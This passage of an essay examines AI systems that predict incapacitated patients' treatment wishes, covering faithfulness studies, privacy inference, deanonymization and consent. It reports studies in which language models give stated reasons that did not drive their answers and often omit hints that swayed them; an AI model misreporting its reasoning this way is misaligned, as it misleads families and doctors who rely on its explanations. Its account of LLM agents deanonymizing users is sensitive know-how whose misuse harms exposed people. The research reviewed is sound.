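Marchegiani argues that families would do better to read the relevant messages themselves. A P4 is supposed to be accurate and, unlike a PPP, to rest on the patient's own values. In her view, if the archive contains statements that bear on the decision, the P4 is unnecessary, and it is worse than reading them because they lose their context in training. If the archive contains no such statements, the P4 has to rely on patterns in other people's writing. It then has the same weakness as a PPP, but is misleading because it appears to be personal.

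The family could not tell which of these had happened. Fine-tuning spreads the patient's text across the model's parameters, and Marchegiani sees no reliable way to trace an answer back to a particular message. Some tracing methods need enormous computing power, and others fail when the model paraphrases.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the archive for relevant passages, and a language model would sort them. The family and doctors would see quotations from the patient for and against a treatment, each with its date, its source and a link to the original. Marchegiani acknowledges that this would expose more of the patient's private life than a prediction alone.

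Her sample output concerns Alice, the woman in the car crash. A clinician asks whether Alice would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage and an extremely low chance of recovery.

| Listed as evidence | What Alice wrote or did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Against treatment | Would not want to live attached to machines | E-mail to her sister, July 2021 |
| Against treatment | Feared being in a coma and unable to communicate | Group chat, March 2019 |
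| Against treatment | Registered as an organ donor | Confirmation e-mail, August 2020 |
| For treatment | Did not want to leave her children alone | Message to her partner during an illness scare, November 2020 |
| For treatment | Thought it terrible to end life support while there was hope | Facebook comment, January 2021 |
| For treatment | Described her faith as a big part of who she is | E-mail to a new colleague, September 2018 |

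Alice's sister could explain what prompted the e-mail of July 2021, and her partner could say how frightened she was in November 2020, but neither could add this kind of context to a probability of 0.7.

But the sorting is open to dispute. Someone can register as an organ donor and still want every possible treatment first. The e-mail about faith does not mention treatment. The Facebook comment is about cases where there is still hope, but the clinician asked about a patient with almost none, so the comment might belong in either group or neither. So the retriever still interprets Alice's words, although her family can see each interpretation and reject it.

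Search can also distort the balance of evidence. Marchegiani accepts that it may miss relevant items and would warn users about this, but a general warning is little help if the software misses more on one side than the other. Suppose a patient made ten remarks against life support, mostly indirect ones about not ending up like his mother, and four in favour that mention ventilators by name. If the search finds only four of the ten against but all four in favour, his family will see genuine quotations that wrongly suggest his remarks were evenly split.

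Nobody seems to have tested how well retrieval software finds evidence of a patient's wishes in real archives. Researchers could ask volunteers to pick out the messages that best show their wishes, then count how many of these the software finds and check whether it correctly identifies which side each one supports.

A retriever may also leave a family with two lists and no answer. Marchegiani considers this a strength, because a single answer would hide the conflict in the evidence. That is right, but predicting wishes was also meant to ease the burden on surrogates. A son who has to weigh his mother's messages against one another may find the decision harder than before.

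### When no single statement is enough

The dilemma assumes that useful evidence comes as statements someone could find and read. But a woman who never wrote about life support may have hated asking her neighbours for help after she broke her leg, praised an aunt who stopped chemotherapy, and kept driving longer than was safe because she dreaded depending on others. These details reflect her own values, and together they might help predict whether she would want a ventilator, though they don't settle it.

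Many weak clues can together change a prediction considerably. Suppose a woman is equally likely to accept or refuse treatment, and her archive contains ten clues, each 1.2 times as common among people who refuse. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds of refusal by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the probability rises from 50% to 86%. If they overlap enough to amount to only three independent clues, the odds rise to about 1.7 and the probability to 63%.

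Earp and colleagues suggest something like this when they say a P4 would infer a person's underlying preferences from broad personal data. The simulations of 1,052 Americans give the idea some support, because they lost little accuracy when researchers deleted most of each interview. If the predictions had depended on a few decisive remarks, accuracy should have fallen more. However, the "digital twins" built from more than 500 answers did hardly better than predictions based on 14 demographic facts. Neither study included questions about treatment, so nobody knows how many patients have data containing many weak but useful clues.

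Marchegiani could answer that a figure like 1.2 can only come from studying other people, which would make the P4 a PPP again. But nearly any inference from a person's words to an unstated wish needs some general knowledge about other people. A daughter uses such knowledge when she reasons that someone who hates being helped would probably hate a nursing home. It seems enough for the clues themselves to be things the patient said or did because of her values, which would exclude her age and her taste in takeaway food.

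So the dilemma doesn't cover every case, and a P4 could be useful in the cases it misses, but those predictions would also be the hardest to check. If ten clues each contribute a little, a list of the top three reasons explains only a small part of the result. No family can judge whether each clue should multiply the odds by 1.2 or by 1.1, though using 1.1 would lower the probability from 86% to 72%. A retriever could show all ten passages, but readers would still have to combine them in their heads.

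### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Language models can give reasons for their answers. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 might cite John's e-mail about Jack's father. People could check that the e-mail existed and judge how relevant it was, but they could not tell from reading it whether it had affected the prediction.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, whether or not that answer matches the patient's wishes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes faithfulness as the clearest gap in how researchers test clinical reasoning, because an explanation can be correct and complete even if the reasoning in it didn't produce the answer.

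This can matter even if the e-mail is real and relevant. Suppose the model would have given John the same 85% chance of refusing without the e-mail, because of his age and sex alone. His family would think the 85% reflected how strong the e-mail was as evidence, when it reflected how men of his age tend to answer.

In many tests of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint at one of the answers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

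Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the hint was someone suggesting an answer, the average was 53.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are all that most families would read.

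The results were no better on medical questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models got 86 to 92% right. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, they chose that answer 74 to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

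The hints were blunt, such as "the correct answer is B", and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably give them weight. But relatives give hints too. A daughter might type, "Dad was always a fighter. Would he want to stay on the ventilator?" If the model's answer matched her view and cited three of her father's messages, she would think she had independent confirmation. Hospitals could reduce this risk by fixing the wording of the question in advance.

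Other researchers remove the evidence that a model cites and see whether its answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues deleted the passages that a model quoted as reasons, one at a time, and only about 10% of deletions changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions, and found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

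These low percentages probably exaggerate the problem. If five findings support a diagnosis, a good doctor will keep it when one is missing, even though all five may have been real reasons for it. This might explain why Bolla and colleagues found a lower rate for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). They suspect that models take shortcuts on questions they get right, but those questions may instead contain more evidence than the answer requires. If a patient's chart and messages agree, deleting either might not change the model's prediction, even if it used both. Researchers would have to delete passages in groups to find out.

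They also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts they cited were the same. If a hospital asked two models about S and both predicted refusal, their agreement would be weaker support for that prediction than it seemed, unless they also relied on the same evidence.

A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, cancer and moral dilemmas. Other language models had to predict the answer to the second case in each pair, with and without the explanation given for the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement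 that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor was right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain would be 0.07 / 0.25, or 28%. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those generated by another model, even a stronger one.

However, between 5 and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all the predictors got the second case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

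Better models may not solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave more faithful self-explanations, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among proprietary models. *An Empirical Study* also found that some instructions made the explanations more like people's but less faithful to the model. A hospital that chose a P4 because its explanations sounded sensible could therefore end up with one whose explanations are less faithful.

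Doctors could adapt the method of Mayne and colleagues to check a model's stated reason at the bedside. If a model predicts that a woman would refuse a ventilator because she feared permanent dependence, the doctor can ask the model whether she would also refuse three days on a ventilator followed by a full recovery. If the model still predicts that she would refuse, the stated reason was probably not the main one.

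### Acknowledging a patient's values without acting on them

A model can mention a patient's values in every explanation and still give them little weight. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this in March 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received descriptions of a cancer case and a heart disease case. Basu added either a statement from the patient, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

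All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13 to 27% of the scale's four-point range. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings moved in the direction Basu expected for 62.5% of the preferences that had an expected direction, and DeepSeek-R1's did so for all of them. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0. The choice of model could therefore change the recommendation more than the patient's values typically did.

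The experiment produced only 104 answers, and nobody knows how large the shifts should have been. A patient's dislike of side effects, for example, might rightly make little difference to the treatment of chest pain. The scale also limited how far ratings could move. A model whose rating started at 2.0 could fall by only one point, which is less than 27% of the full scale. The models rated their own recommendations, and doctors might have rated them differently.

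Even so, the experiment gives families good reason not to be reassured by a phrase like "taking into account her wish to remain independent". Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering did not make it more responsive to them. Having it score each treatment against several criteria seemed to help slightly, but the differences could have been due to chance.

Basu's models recommended treatments, but the test would also work for a model that predicts a patient's wishes. Engineers could reverse a statement in a volunteer's archive, changing "I'd never want to live like that" to "I'd still want to live, even like that". If the prediction hardly changed, the model was not using the statement, even if its explanation cited it.

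### What a family can argue with

Combining data can make a recommendation easier to interpret if people see the sources side by side. A nurse's note from 2021 and a message to a friend from 2024 might give the same reason for refusing a ventilator. Relatives can use the dates and details to tell whether the patient gave that reason on two separate occasions, which most fusion methods cannot do. If the note and the message conflict, relatives can ask what happened in between.

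A single combined number can hide whether the evidence is missing or conflicting. A prediction of 0.5 may mean that the model found nothing relevant, or that the chart strongly suggests refusal while the messages strongly suggest consent. In the first case the family might turn to the patient's best interests, and in the second they should look into the conflict. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each data source before combining them, so the separate predictions can at least be shown.

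Combining data also creates more to read. Nobody will go through ten years of messages, a thick chart and hours of recordings in an emergency, so families would depend on software to choose and summarise the material. This brings back the problems of missing passages and of stated reasons that don't reflect how the software reached its recommendation, and both get worse as the archive grows.

Relatives can also contest some kinds of evidence much more easily than others. If a recommendation is based on a message, a husband can reply that his wife was joking, or that she was talking about her uncle. If it is based on a hesitation score of 0.7 from her voice, he might say that she always talked like that, but to prove it he would need earlier recordings and someone to run the software on them. He would not understand the acoustic measurements behind the score. Facial expression scores are hard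 to contest for the same reasons.

Playing him the recording would be better, since he, unlike the software, is familiar with her voice. He might hear that she was tired or trying not to cry. He and her parents could then discuss the clip as evidence, together with the transcript, which they could not do with a score blended into a final probability.

Rahimzadeh, one of the P4's critics, worries that surrogates who disagree with a prediction will feel they have a greater burden of proof. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already expect relatives to support their views with evidence, and that families can choose not to use the P4. They add that a disagreement could prompt surrogates to notice when they are following their own wishes rather than the patient's. The comparison with doctors works only if the model's evidence is as open to challenge as a doctor's. A doctor who disagrees with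 a patient's son can explain why and be persuaded to change their mind. Choosing not to use the prediction is also difficult when the family is divided, as S's is, because the side it favours will want to use it.

Doctors want to be able to check the reasoning too. For *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany about software that predicts patients' preferences. More than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to understand and retrace how it reached a conclusion. Those who cared more about this were slightly less willing to accept the software (correlation −0.14).

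When asked to describe the risks in their own words, 146 of the doctors mentioned dehumanised decisions, 55 mentioned colleagues relying on the software too much, and 46 mentioned wrong predictions. As benefits, 122 mentioned speed and 88 objectivity. One doctor pointed out that irrational decisions can be legitimate and feared that the software would not account for them.

Earp and colleagues suggest that worries about dehumanisation may come from unfamiliarity with AI. That may be true of some doctors, but the tests of faithfulness give informed people good reason to want to retrace a prediction. The survey also described a fairly simple predictor that used clinical, demographic and personal information from the medical record. It did not ask about voice, facial expression or private messages, and predictions based on these would be harder to retrace.

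A plausible explanation could also increase the overreliance that some of the doctors feared. A junior doctor who might otherwise ask where a 0.8 came from may not ask if the number comes with three fluent sentences about the patient's love of independence, even if those sentences had no effect on it.

### Answers in the patient's own voice

A model fine-tuned on someone's messages can easily answer in that person's style. Marchegiani imagines a P4 that writes, "Please keep me alive, I'm scared of dying," in phrases the family recognises, which she thinks could be deeply distressing. The emotion added by the imitation makes any real evidence of the patient's wishes harder to judge. Even if the messages contain no such evidence, the family may believe the answer because it sounds like the patient.

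She argues this point rather than testing it in an experiment with families. It gets some support from the model fine-tuned on ten years of one volunteer's messages, which captured the person's style better than their opinions. A family could therefore hear a convincing imitation of their mother express a view she never held. If the system also had recordings of her, it could speak the answer in an imitation of her voice, which would presumably be even harder to doubt.

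Marchegiani notes that designers can avoid this by having a second model rewrite the answer in neutral language. "The model estimates a 70% chance that she would refuse" is less moving than a first-person plea, and it makes clear that the patient did not say it. The family would still need to see what she did say, if anything, to know whether the estimate was based on data about her or about people like her.

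## What else would the combined data reveal, and who could misuse it?

The records, recordings and messages that might show whether a patient wants a ventilator can also show whether the patient is gay, religious, pregnant, addicted or suicidal. The patient may have written some of this down, and the rest would be inferred data, meaning facts or guesses that a model derives about a person who never disclosed them. Religion, illness, mood and family ties all affect treatment wishes, so a model that learns to predict those wishes from personal data will tend to learn about them too. Anyone who can ask a P4 about ventilators could also ask it whether the patient ever had an abortion. A predictor that returned only one number about resuscitation would reveal much less, but somebody would still hold its input data.

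### What ordinary text gives away

A few sentences in a post can reveal personal details that the writer never stated. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that mentions traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a crowded mall just before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and a memory of watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. A reader could infer that the writer lives in Doha and is roughly 28 to 33 years old. A reader might also infer that the writer is Muslim, but this is less certain because other people in Doha may use prayer times to tell the time.

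Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested how much a model could learn about a person from a single chat. They drew 240 profiles from an American health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a conversation about feeling low, with instructions to treat personal information as private. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot and, in a separate step, tried to guess 21 facts about the person from the transcript alone. It attempted an average of nine facts per chat, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time.

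| Fact about the person | Chats in which the model made a guess (of 240) | First guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Past or present mental illness | 234 | 94.9% |
| Counselling in the past year | 223 | 91.9% |
| Whether the person has children | 117 | 93.2% |
| Sexual orientation | 43 | 93.0% |
| Current medication | 12 | 83.3% |
| Pregnancy | 0 | – |

Some of these guesses were easier than they look. Most adults are heterosexual, so always guessing that would usually be right. The invented people also talked about depression far more than real people do. GPT-5.4 found evidence of how depressed the person was in 86% of these chats but in 27% of a set of real counselling transcripts. The real transcripts contained more about everyday life. The model found evidence of sexual orientation in 32% of them and of pregnancy status in 28%, but Wang and colleagues had no profiles to check those guesses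 against.

In 2019 Merchant and colleagues checked inferences from Facebook posts against the medical records of 999 patients who had shared both. For 18 of 21 groups of illnesses, the language of the posts improved on predictions from demographics, and it was especially informative about diabetes, anxiety, depression and psychosis. Voice is a weaker source so far. In Chicago, most of the people flagged by the model that screened recorded doctor's visits for cognitive impairment were not impaired.

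### Why linked data reveals more

Suppose a man's chart lists naltrexone, which doctors prescribe for alcohol or opioid dependence and sometimes for other problems. He also writes "eight months today" in a message to his brother. Neither fact reveals much alone, but together they suggest he is recovering from an addiction. A model that combines data streams is designed to make such connections.

Combining data sometimes reveals little more than a single source does. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) had language models infer the race of American voters from their names, with an accuracy of up to 84.7%. Adding facts such as party registration raised the best result to 86.7%. The models also identified the religious sect of Lebanese voters 64.3% of the time. Software could make the same guesses about the people in a patient's phone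 contacts from their names.

Linked facts can also identify someone even when their name is missing. In a city of 100,000 adults, about half are women, perhaps one in 60 of those women is 43, and one in 50 of the 43-year-old women is a nurse, which leaves about 17 people. If the data also include the week the patient went to hospital, and one adult in 200 went that week, probably no one else fits.

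AI agents can now cheaply identify some people from text stripped of direct identifiers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a description of each person based on their posts. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. Most anonymous users would be harder to identify, because people who link their accounts are not trying very hard to hide. But the agent also appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work.

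Removing names from medical notes doesn't guarantee anonymity. In *DIRI* (2024), a language model matched 9% of patients to the right entry in a database of several thousand, even after software had masked every identifier it detected. Masking software also varies in quality. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one trained model found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, whereas dictionary-based tools found 97%. Researchers who ask volunteers to donate their records and messages therefore can't honestly promise them anonymity.

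### When the inference is wrong

Wrong inferences can do as much harm as correct ones. For example, software might look for signs of drug misuse in the messages and voices of 1,000 patients, 5% of whom misuse drugs. If it flags 80% of those who do (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity), it will flag 40 of the 50 patients who misuse drugs and 190 of the 950 who don't. The label would be true for only 40 of the 230 flagged patients, or about 17%.

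A doctor who saw the label might give an unconscious patient too little pain relief or take his past refusals of treatment less seriously. The patient could not object, and the label might stay in his chart after he recovered.

A second data stream would not make the flags reliable. If another program with the same error rates made independent judgements, both programs would correctly flag 32 of the 50 patients and wrongly flag 38 of the 950, so slightly more than half of the flags they agreed on would be wrong. If both programs relied on the same joke about cocaine, their agreement would provide no additional evidence.

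Language models can also be confidently wrong about people. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a 2026 case study, tested six leading models on writing whose style didn't fit the writer's age. The models misjudged the age, their confidence was poorly calibrated, and they didn't correct the mistake when explaining their answers. The study used only three texts, chosen because they were misleading, so it does not measure how often such errors happen.

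### Other people in the archive

An archive also contains information about people who never agreed to be in it. In the example from Earp and colleagues, John's e-mail to Jack is useful evidence about John, but it also mentions that Jack's father had a stroke.

Health records and recordings can also reveal information about other people. If a woman's chart shows that she has the gene for Huntington's disease, it also reveals that each of her children has a 50% chance of having inherited it, and some of them may have chosen not to find out whether they did. A microphone beside her bed would also record the patient in the next bed.

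Marchegiani accepts that her retriever, which shows families the patient's own words, would be more intrusive than a P4. A search for treatment wishes might also reveal the patient's sexual orientation, religion or affair. A quotation linked to the original conversation would confirm such details, which a P4 might only suggest. But the family needs the exact words, the date and the recipient to check the evidence, so making the system easier to check also makes it more intrusive.

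In the case of Alice, the messages in which she confided her religious doubts to a friend may be the best evidence of her wishes, but showing them to her family would reveal the doubts she was hiding. The family might also turn on the friend, and if Alice recovered, she would have to live with the consequences.

A model's explanation of its prediction can reveal secrets even if the quotations are hidden. Alex Smith, a host of GeriPal, imagined an explanation that included several children the surrogate had never heard of.

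A fine-tuned model might repeat private text. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 378,035 notes about patients of American family doctors, then had it write notes about particular patients. But when they gave it only facts an acquaintance might know, such as age, job and number of children, it revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance.

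The AUROC rose to 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV when the researchers supplied the patient's name and date of birth, and the date, doctor and location of the latest visit. With those details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained text copied from the training data. Someone living with the patient could find most of the supplied details in an appointment reminder.

About a third of the copied text was standard wording that revealed nothing personal. The researchers had also trained the model only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to see how bad leaks could get. Still, the result weakens the case that a P4 is the more private option. Ronaghi and colleagues note that models are more likely to memorise repeated text, and Earp and colleagues suggest training a P4 several times on the most important documents. A P4 would be more private than the retriever only if its software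 stopped it from writing freely about the patient.

### Who might misuse it, and why?

No hospital is known to use a complete system of this kind, so no misuse of one has been documented. But some of the feared misuses have close precedents.

David Wendler, who helped to develop the PPP, said on GeriPal that his biggest worry is that an institution could hijack the predictor for profit. He imagined software that predicted that every patient without capacity wanted expensive back surgery and none wanted intensive care that lost the hospital money. A hospital that earns a fee for each treatment gains when the software predicts that patients would consent, while an insurer, or a hospital with a fixed budget, saves money when it predicts that they would refuse. Neither would need to falsify data to change the recommendations. An insurer, for example, could lower the probability of refusal at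 which the software recommends against treatment from 80% to 60%.

Something similar has happened with other medical software. Practice Fusion, an American maker of health-record software, admitted in 2020 that it had taken money from an opioid manufacturer in return for alerts designed to increase opioid prescriptions. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that between 2020 and 2022 the insurer UnitedHealthcare more than doubled the rate at which it refused to cover care after a hospital stay, while automating more of its reviews. Neither case involved predictions of patients' wishes. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, another guest on GeriPal, was more optimistic than Wendler because she expected regulators to require more transparency.

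Doctors could also bias decisions without changing the model, by consulting it only when they disagree with the family. Teva Brender asked on the podcast whether they would do this. Suppose 100 families ask for treatment and 100 decline it, and 68% of each group are right about what the patient wants. Doctors who favour stopping treatment consult the model only about the first 100 patients. If the model is right 70% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the families', it predicts refusal for about 43 of them, 20 of whom actually want treatment. Nobody checks the second group, where 32 patients want treatment that their families declined. Hospitals could avoid this by using the model for every eligible patient or for none.

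Such manipulation could harm patients with no surrogate the most. Wendler pointed out that a prediction might be the only evidence of their wishes, and that they have no relative to object if it makes no sense.

Relatives may have their own motives. S's husband and parents already disagree about her feeding tube. Either side could delete messages before handing over her phone, or reword the question until the model gave the answer they wanted. In other families, somebody might stand to inherit, or might search the archive for material to use in a custody dispute. These misuses are feared rather than documented, but Ronaghi and colleagues cite research linking the exposure of health information to violence between people who know each other and to discrimination by insurers and employers.

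Employers could use inferred data to avoid hiring people who might become ill or pregnant. There are no reports of an employer using a model of patient intent in this way, but employers have secretly collected health data before. In 2002 the American railway BNSF agreed to pay $2.2 million after testing workers for a genetic trait without their knowledge.

Police already use private messages in investigations. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave police in Nebraska messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills. Both later pleaded guilty to related charges and were jailed. A model that predicts a patient's wishes would give investigators one place to look for a person's messages, medical history and recordings, along with guesses about things the person never wrote down.

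### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A patient who gives an archive to a company at 30 may not need a prediction until 80, and by then another company may own the data. In 2025 the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt and sold its customers' data to a non-profit led by its co-founder. In October 2026 Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy and offered users' conversations for sale, leading to a dispute over even more intimate data.

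Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale of user data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The data for sale also included risk scores the company had assigned to users it had flagged. These scores are inferred data, so a buyer gets judgements about people as well as their own words.

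Character.AI's users had good reason to expect privacy. The company's policy said it did not sell personal information for money. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a therapist character that promised testers anything they shared would stay "just between you and me".

State governments tried to limit the sale. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), 39 states and Washington, DC, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, as did the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. The states also set out nine conditions for the sale, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract.

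The lead bidder was a company created only a day before Character.AI chose it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm called Octave Advisors was behind the bidder. By then 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. They objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

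The same bidder won the auction in early December with an offer that *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts at over $32 million. The company says user data will move to the new owner, except the accounts and data of under-18s. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) notes that a court hearing was still to come. It is therefore documented that a company offered intimate conversations for sale despite its assurances and chose a buyer, but misuse by that buyer is still only a fear.

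### What monitoring is like for dying patients

Collecting data can burden patients even if nobody misuses it. *When Ubiquitous Health Data Stops Helping* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 25 terminally ill patients and eight doctors in China about bedside monitors, wearable devices and health apps. Twenty-two of the patients said they checked the same data repeatedly, usually without clearly understanding what it meant.

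One man with kidney failure watched his glucose curve to see how much time he had left. Another patient, who could barely turn over in bed, kept getting reminders to walk more, which felt to him like being told he could no longer do anything. A woman who found it hard to ignore her wristband asked the interviewer to help her turn it off.

Hospital patients found bedside monitors the hardest to avoid, because the numbers stayed in view even when they tried not to look. Some stopped checking their apps for a while, then started again in case they had missed something important. They wanted to see less data and get more support for their comfort and for themselves as people, but they did not want to end all monitoring.

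The study cannot show how common these feelings are elsewhere, because 21 of the 25 patients were in hospital and the researchers recruited through a network of public hospitals. The devices also measured patients' bodies rather than predicting their wishes. A camera that recorded facial expressions without displaying numbers might cause less anxious checking, but it would be just as hard to escape. A patient who knew that software was scoring her face might also worry about what a grimace could lead to. She might start hiding pain or tears, which would be bad for her and make the recordings less informative.

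### How well could safeguards work?

Earp and colleagues point out that hospitals can run open models on their own computers, so no personal data has to leave the building. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* adds that data agreements and hospital policies often forbid sending notes to outside models. Local processing protects patients from an AI company's data breach or bankruptcy, but not from a hospital that wants to save money, curious staff or police with a warrant.

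As a compromise, a local model can hold the full record and send outside models only what they need. *PrivMeSA*, a medical system described in 2026, works this way. Each message may look harmless by itself, so the developers test the messages together. They have a language model combine all the facts sent out during a hospital visit and count how many of 205,504 patients fit them. If ten or fewer fit, they consider the patient re-identifiable. Developers of a model of patient intent could run the same test before sending anything to an outside company.

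Hospitals could also restrict staff and relatives to a fixed list of treatment questions. The software would reject any others and record every question and who asked it. This would stop a relative from asking whether the patient was gay, but it would also prevent doctors from testing a prediction with follow-up questions. Hospitals could allow a trained ethics consultant to ask these.

If the hospital deleted the messages, copies of their content would remain in a fine-tuned model, a search index, backups and any inferred scores, so it would have to delete those too. But it might need to keep some evidence in case the family later challenged the decision. Copying the key passages into the chart would preserve them, but every doctor who later opened the chart would see them. A separate, sealed file with a fixed deletion date would be safer.

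Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person, bound by confidentiality, should review the retriever's results before the family sees them. The reviewer could remove an irrelevant reference to an affair, or replace a friend's name with "a close friend". This seems the most useful safeguard against needless exposure, though it means one more stranger reads the patient's private messages. An impartial reviewer may also be hard to find. Eric Widera, Smith's co-host on GeriPal, noted that the ethics committees that help decide for patients without surrogates are generally part of the hospital.

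Some evidence of a patient's wishes could not be fully explained without revealing a secret. Suppose a married woman told only her lover that she would refuse a feeding tube. The reviewer could tell her husband that she had said this to someone she trusted, without saying who. But he would then have to take the reviewer's word for how seriously she meant it, because he could not question the person she told.

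## Who can consent, and what does the law allow?

People usually consent to medical care shortly before they receive it, when they can still ask questions and change their minds. Doctors would use a model of patient intent only after the patient can no longer consent. Therefore, either the patient must agree years in advance, before anyone knows what the illness or the software will be like, or somebody else must agree later.

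Ruth, an invented patient, is 62 and wants her doctors to have the best possible estimate of her wishes. She attempted suicide in her twenties and has told only her brother, in the same messages where she describes what she thinks of ventilators. Her son, who would be her surrogate, doesn't know. Ruth wants the prediction but doesn't want the attempt revealed, so a permission form has to ask about disclosure as well as prediction.

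### Advance consent, a surrogate's consent and public data

Earp and colleagues would ideally have patients consent in advance to each kind of data. They would record conversations with doctors only after explaining the purpose and the risks. (One critic, Mertes, worries that patients will speak less openly if they know someone is recording them.)

Consent by type of data suits Ruth better than a single yes or no, but it is still too coarse. Her messages are the model's best evidence, but if she includes them, her son may read about the suicide attempt. She needs a form that also lets her choose who may see the evidence, so that she can let software search her messages and let an independent reviewer, but not her son, read what it finds.

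Such a form soon gets long, since five kinds of data and three possible audiences make 15 choices. Patients also can't foresee later uses of their data, so hospitals would have to ask again every few years. Someone who agreed in 2010 to share her Facebook posts had little reason to expect that software would infer illnesses from them.

If the patient never gave consent, a surrogate could. But the surrogate should base that decision on what the patient would have allowed, which means guessing one wish to predict another. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a study in which surrogates correctly identified patients' wishes about taking part in research in only a little over half of cases. Agreeing to research is different from giving access to personal data, but the result suggests that surrogates may often be wrong about that too.

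Ruth's son is especially badly placed because he can't weigh the harm of exposure. He doesn't know there is anything to expose, and reading the messages to find out would itself cause that harm. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates must follow the ethical and legal standards for authorising the use of another person's data, but that doesn't settle what he should do.

Using only public data would keep Ruth's messages private. But if she follows a suicide-prevention charity and posts something sad on the same date every year, a model might still infer what happened, which she never chose to make public. The prediction would also be poor, because her views on ventilators are in her messages. Only advance consent could give her both a good prediction and secrecy, and most patients will not have given it.

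### Withdrawal, and the other half of the conversation

While Ruth has capacity, she can withdraw her consent, and the hospital can delete her data and any model trained on it. After she loses capacity, it is harder to say what counts as withdrawal. Suppose she agreed at 62 to bedside recording and at 75, with dementia, keeps covering the camera with a towel. She may not understand what the camera is for, so covering it is probably not a considered decision. But she minds the camera now, and the video would reveal little about her earlier wishes, so staff should turn it off.

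The power of Ruth's son to withdraw consent on her behalf also needs limits. If he could withdraw it at any time, he could wait for the prediction and withdraw consent only if he disliked the result. The hospital could require him to decide before he sees the prediction, and Ruth could state in advance whether he may withdraw consent at all.

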